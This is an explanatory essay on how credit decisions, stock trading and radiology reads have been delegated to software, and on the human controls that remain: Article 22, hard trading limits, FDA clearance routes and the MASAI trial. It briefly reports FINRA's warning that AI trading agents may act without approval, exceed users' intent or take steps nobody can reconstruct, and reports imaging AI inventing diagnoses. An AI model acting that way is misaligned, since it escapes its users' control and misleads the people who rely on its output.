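By contrast, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

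After a bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor credit score, SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that this rule did not apply to it because it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in effect looking at who had real authority over the loan rather than at the bank's formal authority. The law firm TLT notes that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

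The ruling also closed a gap in accountability. As TLT explains, the bank couldn't tell applicants how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell them if it hadn't made a decision. Another law firm, Bristows, adds in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In 2025 a court ruled that the customer must get an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, but it need not hand over the algorithm, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* from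 CDBF reports. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

These rulings make scoring companies more accountable, but they may not return credit decisions to people. A bank can still rely on one of the exceptions to Article 22's prohibition. It can also ask an employee to review each application, but if the employee nearly always follows the score, the score still determines the outcome. The SCHUFA case is evidence that Article 22 was a weak constraint, since banks had come to follow the score in almost all cases despite the prohibition.

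Britain dropped the general prohibition on 5 February 2026, when new rules replaced Article 22 in UK law. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. According to a summary published by Chambers, the tighter restrictions now cover only significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An ordinary loan decision based on income and past repayments can therefore be fully automatic, though applicants can still ask for a person to review the result afterwards.

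In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar change in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments also resisted. Their April 2026 compromise, set out in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition but made the contract exception easier to use by letting a lender count an automated decision as "necessary" even if a person could have made it. That clarification could matter to lenders almost as much as removing the ban.

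Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. But talks on the final law couldn't start until the European Parliament had settled its own position, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 and the court's interpretation of it remain in force.

### Why so little stood in the way

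A default usually costs the lender only a few thousand dollars, which the interest from other borrowers covers. If defaults rise, managers can raise the score cutoff the next day. Refused applicants can often apply elsewhere, though this helps less when every lender buys the same score, because an error in an applicant's credit file then affects every application.

Lenders can also check a score's predictions, since most bad loans go bad within a few years. But they can't see whether the people they refused would have repaid, so it is easy to show that a score reduces defaults and hard to show that it shuts out good borrowers. The good borrowers who are refused have the strongest reason to object, but they seldom know that they have been wronged and have no obvious way to find each other.

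The lender that chose to automate also kept the extra profit, and it didn't need its loan officers' agreement. They were employees, no licence reserved the work for them, and no American law required their signature on an ordinary consumer loan. They could argue that they knew their customers better, but the lender could test that claim against repayment records.

Even so, some lenders kept human underwriters. Khoei found that Capital One and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on automated underwriting between 2018 and 2022, while Nissan's finance company still assessed more than half its loans by hand and Fifth Third Bank assessed all of its loans that way. These companies operated under the same national laws and could buy similar technology, so neither the laws nor the technology can explain the difference. Khoei suggests that some lenders value underwriters for dealing with car dealers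 and handling unusual packages of loans, insurance and servicing. If so, underwriters kept their jobs partly because they did more than predict who would repay.

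## What did stock traders give up to algorithms, and what did people keep?

People gave up individual decisions more completely in stock trading than in lending, mainly because speed matters more in trading. A lender that takes a day to assess an application by hand may lose some customers to faster rivals but can stay in business, whereas a stock trader who takes one second to approve an order may find that the price is no longer available.

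### What the algorithm decides

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 200,000 shares of a company, and about 2 million of the company's shares change hands on a normal day. A single order for all 200,000 would push up the price. The fund's trader therefore gives the job to an algorithm, with a maximum price of $50.50 and a deadline of the end of the day. The algorithm then works through a series of smaller decisions:

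1. **Size.** It cuts the order into small "child" orders. If the target is 10% of trading volume and 5,000 shares changed hands in the last minute, it tries to buy about 500 in the next.
2. **Timing.** It spreads the child orders unevenly, so that other traders can't easily spot a large buyer.
3. **Price.** It either pays the current asking price or bids a cent less and waits.
4. **Venue.** It picks one of the many exchanges and private trading systems where the shares trade.
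5. **Follow-up.** If the market moves, it cancels the order and sends a new one.

By evening the algorithm may have sent thousands of orders. The trader made one decision, about what to buy and on what terms.

The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, counts trading as algorithmic if a computer sets any term of an order apart from the venue. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) adds that a firm can't avoid the rules by having a trader authorise each order, because the computer has still chosen the terms. The European court took a similar view of credit scores in the SCHUFA case.

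### Why nobody can approve each order

Other algorithms belong to market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell the same stock all day and profit from the spread, the small gap between the two prices. Suppose one offers to buy 1,000 shares at $99.99 and sell 1,000 at $100.01. On ordinary trades it earns about one cent a share, or $10 per 1,000 shares.

Then good news makes the shares worth $100.10. A faster firm buys 1,000 shares at the old price of $100.01 before the market maker can change it. The market maker loses $90 to the faster firm, as much as it earns from nine ordinary trades, so it earns nothing overall if one trade in ten goes this way.

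The slow firm could protect itself by asking $100.05 from the start, which would cut the loss to $50. But ordinary customers would then buy from the faster firm, which can safely ask $100.01 because it can withdraw the offer in time. The slow firm would mostly make sales when its price was wrong. Once one firm lets a machine change its prices, rivals that still rely on a person to do it lose money.

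The delays that matter in algorithmic trading are much shorter than human reaction time, which is roughly 250,000 microseconds (millionths of a second) for a flash of light. Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, a study of the last minutes of the New York trading day, report that a burst of data at 3:55 pm slows the exchange's feed by 140 microseconds, about 16% of the usual delay. They suggest the slowdown may favour subscribers with better connections.

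Exchanges could weaken the race for speed by matching orders in batches, say ten times a second, so that a lead of a few microseconds would seldom matter. Hu and Murphy cite theoretical work in which such frequent auctions make traders compete on price instead of speed. But a tenth of a second is still far too short for anyone to read and approve an order.

### How the trading floor emptied

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) used to assign each stock to a specialist, a member of the exchange who ran its auction and had a duty to keep trading orderly. Brokers carried their customers' orders to the specialist on foot. In Fortune's *A day in the quiet life of a NYSE floor trader* (2013), a broker recalls that brokers could see who wanted to buy and sell by walking into the crowd around a stock, and that the talk there helped them decide how aggressively to trade.

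In 2003 the exchange began to phase in software that automatically updated each share's best prices, a job specialists had done by hand. Spreads then narrowed, especially for large companies, which is good evidence that the software was better at this task in real use. The exchange went much further at the end of 2006 with its Hybrid market, which greatly expanded electronic trading and reduced trading on the floor (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007, *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*).

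Regulation helps explain the timing. An older rule had barred other markets from trading at prices worse than the NYSE's, even when customers had to wait for a person at the NYSE to fill their orders. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted new rules that protected only prices at which a computer could fill an order immediately. In 2006 the exchange stopped being owned by its members, which weakened the people with the most to lose from automation.

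The exchange's share of trading fell from more than three-quarters to a third in four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010). Financial Planning's *NYSE Brokers Dwindle to 800* reports that specialists went from taking part in one trade in seven to one in 30 within five years. The number of floor brokers fell from about 2,000 to a few hundred by early 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). Such a quick change is roughly what one would expect if a legal rule had been holding delegation back, although computers also became faster and cheaper in those years.

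There is no single reliable figure for the share of trading that algorithms now do. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* quotes 2022 estimates of 60–73% of American share volume. Markets Media's *How U.S. Liquidity Is Being Redefined* puts the share of high-frequency firms and non-bank market makers at close to 45% in 2025, but that leaves out the algorithms everyone else uses. ESMA's February 2026 briefing describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception. Roytburg (2025), in *AI trading is flooding Wall Street*, reported that the exchange's computers handle 1.2 trillion order messages a day, three times as many as four years earlier. That would be about 50 million a second if they all arrived during regular trading hours.

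### What happened when the floor closed

On 23 March 2020 the NYSE closed its floor because of Covid-19 but kept trading electronically. Every earlier closure had stopped all trading. Two teams of economists used the closure to test whether the people who still worked on the floor were useful, and the teams seem to disagree.

*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared NYSE shares with similar ones on Nasdaq, which was already fully electronic. After the NYSE closed its floor, its spreads widened and its pricing errors grew relative to Nasdaq's. The errors were already small, and they rose by 2–6%, according to University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). The floor then reopened in two partial stages. After comparing these stages, the researchers concluded that people who meet in person pass on useful information that algorithms lack.

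Hu and Murphy studied the closing auction, which sets each day's official closing price. Before the auction, the exchange publishes forecasts of that price and the number of shares that will trade. Most traders had to submit their orders by 3:50 pm, but floor brokers could enter or cancel orders until ten seconds before the 4 pm close. When the floor shut, the share of the final volume already matched at 3:55 rose from 56% to 84%, and the forecast price was more than a percentage point closer to the final price. Both changes largely reversed when the floor reopened.

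Some of that improvement was almost automatic, because without the brokers' late orders everyone had to commit earlier, so the forecast included more of the orders. That part of the improvement is little evidence of whether brokers have good judgement. The exchange could let everyone send late orders electronically, or let no one send them.

A better test of the auction is whether its prices hold. If a share jumps at the close and falls back the next morning, the jump probably reflected a temporary shortage of sellers. In Hu and Murphy's data from 2011 to 2018, about two-thirds of such moves reversed overnight on the NYSE, compared with about a quarter to a third on Nasdaq. During the closure, NYSE closing prices moved further from the last quotes than before, but the reversals didn't get significantly stronger or weaker. The published version of *Vestigial Tails?* goes further, saying the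 evidence from the closure supports the view that late floor orders make closing prices less efficient.

The two studies conflict most directly over the auctions. An early draft by Brogaard and colleagues, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found that closing the floor did the most harm around the opening and closing auctions. Both results could be right, since a floor can help trading around an auction while making the forecast of the auction's outcome less accurate.

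Both studies also assume that NYSE and Nasdaq shares would have changed in similar ways if the floor had stayed open. That is a strong assumption for March 2020, because Nasdaq has more technology companies and the Federal Reserve announced a large programme of support for company borrowing on the day the floor closed. The staged reopening makes the spread result more convincing, because any other explanation would also have to fit the reopening dates.

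Neither study compared a person and a machine doing the same job. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 80% of the exchange's volume was already electronic. The successors to the specialists kept working remotely, while the floor brokers couldn't trade at all. The closure can therefore show that a mostly automated market works a little better with a trading floor, but not that brokers choose better trades than algorithms.

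The brokers also survived partly because keeping them served the exchange's interests. Hu and Murphy estimate that the higher fees on late floor orders brought it an extra $52–101 million in 2018. Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* cites an industry analysis that found no significant drop in the exchange's market share when the floor shut.

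### The limits people kept

People still choose much of what to own. *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets* (Lim, Singh and Stobo, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of 150 asset managers, in which 40% used AI to analyse large datasets and 25% used it in making investment decisions. That share has probably risen since. Once people have chosen what to own, they exercise most of their remaining control through limits, the fourth rung on the ladder.

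| Control | Who sets it | What happens at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | The client or fund manager | The algorithm may not buy outside an agreed list or amount |
| Capital limit | The trading firm's risk managers | Software rejects orders that would put too much money at risk |
| Price and size checks | The firm's trading, risk and compliance staff | Software rejects the order |
| Price band for one share | Exchanges, with the SEC's approval | Trades can't take place outside the band, and trading may pause for five minutes |
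| Market-wide halt | Exchanges, with the SEC's approval | All share trading stops for 15 minutes after a 7% fall, and for the day after a 20% fall |
| Shutdown switch | The firm or the exchange | Someone cancels all of an algorithm's orders and blocks new ones |

Only the last of these normally needs a person to act at the time. For the others, people choose a number in advance and software enforces it. Two failures explain why.

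### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as fast. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. The Los Angeles Times reported the following week that regulators suspected the new high-speed exchanges. The regulators' full investigation later traced the start of the crash to an investment fund that was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 stock index.

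Someone at the fund had set its algorithm to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, without a price or time limit that could have restrained it. High-speed firms bought some of the contracts and began trading them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, an algorithm with that instruction goes from selling 900 a minute to 3,600, even if most of the extra volume is the same contracts changing hands.

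The fall in futures ended after an automatic rule on the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Shares had less protection, because the market-wide halt at the time applied only after a fall of at least 10%. The NYSE slowed trading in fast-moving shares, but the same shares went on trading elsewhere, some of them for one cent. Slowing trading on a single exchange does little if orders can go to another, so the SEC and the exchanges later introduced price bands that apply everywhere. NYSE's *Trading Hours* explains that each band extends a set percentage above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes.

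The SEC also adopted the Market Access Rule in 2010. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the rule requires brokers with direct access to the market to have controls against mistaken and duplicate orders, and against orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, one of the largest American trading firms, nearly destroyed itself.

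On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's software failed to track which orders it had filled, so it kept sending more. It sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Knight lost more than $460 million.

People at Knight Capital had chances to stop the faulty orders. Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* reports that a Knight system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, though nobody had designed those emails as alarms. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight also had a tool that monitored its risk, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. Nothing happened when Knight exceeded its risk limit, and the orders kept going out while technicians looked for the fault.

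Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). Its loss was far larger and gave other firms a much better reason to check their software. Exchanges later added their own shutdown switches.

### Can someone control a trade by setting a limit?

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, the firm would have lost $100 million if a supervisor had taken ten minutes to confirm the fault and press a switch. An automatic cut-off at $5 million would have acted in about 30 seconds. The supervisor has formal authority over every order but can't examine any of them in time, so in practice the software determines what the firm trades. Whoever set the cut-off has real control over how much the firm can lose, but not over which trades it makes.

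This kind of control works only if the limit is well chosen and the software can't send orders without checking it. ESMA's guidance says firms should compare the running total of child orders with the original order, a check that would have caught Knight's fault. Firms must also have "hard blocks", limits that stop an order outright and that a trader can't override, even with someone else's consent. Changing a hard block requires a review involving risk and compliance staff.

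The regulator also had a human error in mind. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's automated controls were there to catch such mistakes, as pitch challenges are in baseball. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order, but the trader overrode a pop-up containing 711 softer warnings, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Nordic share prices briefly crashed, and ESMA then reviewed firms' controls.

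A firm's own limits can't prevent a crash that many firms cause together, because each may stay within its limits while all of them sell or stop buying. Market-wide trading halts are meant for that case. They also return some control to people, since a 15-minute halt is long enough to read the news, cancel an algorithm or decide that shares have become cheap. Halts stopped American trading four times in March 2020, but it is hard to know whether they calmed anyone, because we can't observe what would have happened without them.

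### AI agents that trade

Ordinary trading algorithms follow a strategy that someone has written and tested. An AI agent can turn a loose instruction into its own strategy, which makes it harder to decide in advance what to limit. In December 2025 FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, warned that agents might act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, and take so many steps that nobody could reconstruct what had happened. A month later it asked firms how they were using agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

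So far regulators have mostly extended existing rules to AI. ESMA says firms should consider testing again after retraining a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested one. A firm that buys its algorithm remains fully responsible for following the rules. In May 2026 SEC chair Paul Atkins rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime, but said the speed at which its errors could spread was new, as reported in FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*.

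Responsibility is less clear when the person using the agent is an ordinary investor. In June 2026 a group of Democrats in Congress asked Atkins to spell out the legal responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). Three months later the online broker Robinhood offered trading agents to all its roughly 29 million customers.

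A Robinhood agent trades from a separate account, and its owner can cap how much it trades at a time. The owner can also require it to ask before each trade, so human approval is now optional. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that over 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents under an earlier, more technical version, and that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is around 200 transactions a day per account, far more than most owners would approve one by one, though the count may include requests that aren't trades. Robinhood says it isn't giving financial advice and compares following an agent's suggestion to asking the internet or a friend. But an agent can also place the order itself, and it remains unclear who would be liable if it placed a disastrous one.

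## Why do radiologists still sign the report?

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, still sign nearly every report, long after software took over most of the decisions that loan officers and floor brokers used to make. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", and Knowable Magazine reports that he expected computers to replace them within five years.

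Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, describes a 2017 model called CheXNet that was more accurate than a panel of radiologists on a test of detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

The profession grew anyway. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. A 2026 article in Knowable Magazine cites a projection that the number of radiologists will grow by at least 26% over the next three decades, or a little under 1% a year.

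Estimates of how many radiologists use AI depend on what counts as use. Issue Number One, a student journalism site in New York, puts routine use at around 30% of American radiologists in 2025. Rishi Seth writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that roughly half now use AI in some capacity.

### One finding at a time

Most of these tools do only part of a radiologist's job, because they look for one finding in one type of image, such as rib fractures on a chest CT (an X-ray scan taken in slices). A radiologist reading the same scan is responsible for everything in it, including a tumour nobody was looking for. According to Works in Progress, about 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer, but these cover only a minority of American scans.

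The tools can also perform worse at a new hospital, by as much as 20 percentage points, so one that caught 90 of every 100 pneumonia cases where its makers trained it might catch only 70 elsewhere. Hospitals use different scanners and keep records differently, and developers often train on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, which doctors also find easiest. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Of the tools in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested on data from a single hospital.

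Reading scans is also only part of the job, but people disagree about how large a part. Radiologists followed at three hospitals in 2012 spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Mousa concludes that AI can replace only a small share of their work. A reader of Mousa's article objected that the other 64% includes meals, as well as teaching and surgical procedures that many radiologists don't do. The reader expected a typical radiologist to spend most of the day on images. Software that halves reading time would free 18% of the day if reading takes 36% of it, and 35% if reading takes 70%.

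General models have begun to remove the single-finding limit. In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray tool, which uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The tool locates lung nodules, collapsed lungs and several other abnormalities (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). But it is still a computer-aided detection tool, which means that it marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to judge (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*).

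Other companies want their software to draft the report itself. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to Aidoc's First Read, which writes preliminary text for chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026)). In November it gave the same status to a foundation model that drafts reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)). Breakthrough status gives a company more help from the FDA during its review, but not permission to sell the product.

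If the FDA clears such tools, radiologists may keep formal authority while losing some real authority. A radiologist with 100 good drafts to sign and little time for each is much like the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, who gains less by checking as the subordinate becomes better informed.

General models can also fail in ways that a radiologist would not. Stanford researchers found that AI imaging tools could invent diagnoses for X-rays they had never analysed, according to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*, an article on Nurse.org. By late 2026, AI could look for more than one thing on a chest X-ray, but no tool had taken over the full range of scans that a radiologist reads.

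### Two routes past the regulator

The FDA treats assistive tools, whose output a doctor must review, very differently from autonomous tools, which can report a result without that review.

| Type of tool | What it may do | What its maker must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage (assistive) | Move urgent scans up the queue and alert a doctor | It is accurate and helps doctors reach urgent scans sooner |
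| Diagnostic aid (assistive) | Tell a doctor how suspicious a lesion looks | It performs as well as a similar tool already on the market |
| Autonomous | Report a result that no doctor has checked | It is accurate and refuses any image it can't read reliably |

The legal definitions of assistive tools limit what they may do. Under the FDA's entry for triage software, the only information the software may provide from its analysis is an alert or a place in the queue. For diagnostic aids, the US federal regulation *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* leaves decisions about diagnosis and treatment to "the clinical user". A hospital that let such a tool report alone would be using it for a purpose the FDA hadn't cleared.

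Autonomous tools must meet a higher standard because their errors are correlated. Without a doctor checking each image, one software fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. The best-known autonomous tool, IDx-DR, is used outside radiology, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the back of the eye. It accepts only adults not previously diagnosed with the disease, and if glare or poor focus spoils the pictures, it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist.

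In early 2026 the AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let experienced manufacturers release several kinds of assistive tools without a review of each one. The FDA refused on 1 April. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the idea. The FDA said that for one category of tool it had put every application over several years on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants had already won clearance for a similar product.

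Harrison.ai's petition argued that radiologists would readily notice if a tool got worse. The FDA replied that a radiologist who sees a suspicious mark on a mammogram often can't tell without a biopsy whether the software is right. This is a good reason to test the software before sale, but it is also a problem for the assistive route, which relies on a doctor's review to catch the software's mistakes.

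According to Seth's 2026 article, the FDA has cleared no autonomous tool for reading X-rays or other scans, and current systems are approved only to support a doctor's decision. Mammography has an extra barrier, because eCFR's *§ 900.12 Quality standards* requires anyone who interprets mammograms to be a licensed doctor with special training, who must normally have read at least 960 in the past two years. Even if the FDA cleared software to read mammograms without a doctor, the agency would probably have to change this rule before a clinic could use it that way.

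Companies have got further in Europe. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for software that reports chest X-rays on its own when they show no abnormalities. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first such certificate for breast screening. Its software can report a mammogram as clearly normal without a radiologist, but every other mammogram still goes to at least one radiologist. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, notes that the certificate covers only organised screening of the general population, not women with symptoms, and that Vara's main study tested a different way of using the software.

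### Computer-aided mammography

Regulators and radiologists had reason to be cautious about mammography software, because they had adopted it once before based on good test results. In the 1990s companies developed programs that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram, and in trials radiologists did better with the marks than without them. The FDA approved the software in 1998. From 2001 Medicare, the government insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it. By 2010 radiologists used it on about 74% of American mammograms.

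Software for reading mammograms didn't work nearly as well in ordinary clinics. One study covered 430,000 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics, seven of which had introduced the software. Doctors who used it ordered 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers, and several other large studies had similar results. A review found that a second human reader caught more cancers and slightly reduced the number of women called back for further tests. The software increased callbacks by 10% without catching more cancers. Works in Progress reports that Medicare ended the extra payment for using the software in 2018.

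The extra payment probably helps explain why a tool with so little benefit spread so widely. A clinic that did 10,000 mammograms a year could earn an extra $70,000, whether or not the software found more cancers. The software was also easy to accept because a radiologist still read every image and signed every report.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that newer software does better comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening in 2021 and 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1–9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

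| Result | AI group | Standard group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading. The trial's main measure, though, was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group.

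In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) set out to show that AI support was not much worse than two radiologists. They decided in advance that up to 20% more interval cancers would be acceptable. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is below 1.20, so AI support met that standard. But the range also includes 1, so the 12% drop in interval cancers could easily be chance.

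The improvement in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group this is

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had about 75 more of these, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Researchers assigned the women at random, so the two groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. Many of the extra ones would therefore probably have come to light more than two years later, or never. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial was too short to show whether finding them saved lives.

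The trial also took place in one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, as the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). Even so, it is far better evidence than the old software had when it spread across America, because it randomised ordinary screening patients and followed them afterwards. It showed superiority in real use, but for radiologists working with the software. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't show how the software would have done alone.

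### Replacing the second reader

Many European programmes, including Germany's, have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, but they are short of radiologists (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). They can easily delegate part of the work to AI, because they can remove one reader and still have a doctor sign every report.

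Standard screening of 1,000 women takes 2,000 readings. If two radiologists read 120 of the mammograms and one reads the other 880, the total falls to 1,120, the same 44% reduction as in MASAI. The table compares this arrangement with two that are more ambitious. The split between cases in each row is invented.

| Arrangement | Readings by radiologists | What the software decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
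| Two radiologists read everything | 2,000 | Nothing |
| Software chooses 120 mammograms for a second radiologist | 1,120 | Who gets a second human opinion |
| Software is the second reader for everyone | 1,000, plus any disagreements | Its own verdict on each mammogram |
| Software clears 600 women and two radiologists read the rest | 800 | Who gets a normal result |

In the second and third arrangements, a radiologist still sees each mammogram and so can still sign off on it, even though the software does work that another radiologist used to do. In the last arrangement, no radiologist signs off for 600 women. Vara's certificate allows that kind of arrangement. According to Hall (2026) in *The Reading Room Podcast*, the Korean company Lunit announced in September 2026 that its software would act as an autonomous second reader in Stockholm.

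Software can be a useful second reader even if it is no better than the person it replaces, as long as it makes different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, imagines software that finds 95% of lung nodules while radiologists find 90%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 0.5% of nodules (5% of 10%). In practice their misses overlap, because faint nodules are hard for both to find, and two readers also raise more false alarms. But the example shows why a hospital might sensibly keep a radiologist who is less accurate than the software.

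American clinics can't take this intermediate step so easily, because normally only one radiologist reads a screening mammogram. If software replaced that radiologist, no doctor would see the image.

### When faster reading creates more work

Hinton's prediction assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists if machines did more of the reading. Whether they would depends on how the number of scans changes. Suppose a department reads 100 scans a day at 12 minutes each, and software reduces the time to 9 minutes.

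| Scans per day | Minutes per scan | Radiologist hours per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (before) | 12 | 20 |
| 120 | 9 | 18 |
| 133 | 9 | 20 |
| 160 | 9 | 24 |

The department needs more radiologist time only if the number of scans grows by more than a third. In general, if software saves a fraction *s* of the time per scan, total hours rise when the number of scans grows by more than

*s* / (1 − *s*)

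If software cuts the time radiologists spend on each scan by 25%, the number of scans must grow by 33% to keep their total workload the same. A 50% cut requires twice as many scans, and a 90% cut requires ten times as many. Growing demand can therefore protect radiologists from software that makes them somewhat faster, but offers little protection from software that does nearly all the reading.

Something like the milder case happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists became 27% more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive on CT within a year, and the hospital laid none of them off. In the United States, waits for an X-ray report after an emergency visit fell from 76 hours to 38, and doctors began ordering scans they would once have reserved for exceptional cases. Scans per insured American patient rose 60% from 2000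 to 2008. That growth would more than offset a 27% gain in productivity, but not a 98% gain. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different countries and scanners were also getting faster.

It is much less clear that AI has had the same effect. Most radiologists weren't using it routinely in 2025, and some who do say it slows them down. Langlotz explains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that radiologists have to check each of the software's detections to work out which are false. Scans were increasing for other reasons anyway. Older people have them at least twice as often as everyone else, and Issue Number One quotes a researcher who says busy emergency doctors use them as a shortcut. An ageing population explains why hospitals are hiring more radiologists at least as well as AI does, although Seth writes that the hiring is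 "due to AI".

Rising demand explains why radiologists have plenty of work, but not why they still have to sign the reports. If anything, a hospital that can't find enough radiologists has more reason to let software report some scans alone.

### The dispute over New York's hospitals

On 25 March 2026, Mitchell Katz, the head of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a panel of hospital executives that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were willing to take on the regulations. Under his plan, described in Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, AI would read mammograms and X-rays first and radiologists would check only those it flagged as abnormal. Katz expected "major savings" and better access to breast screening.

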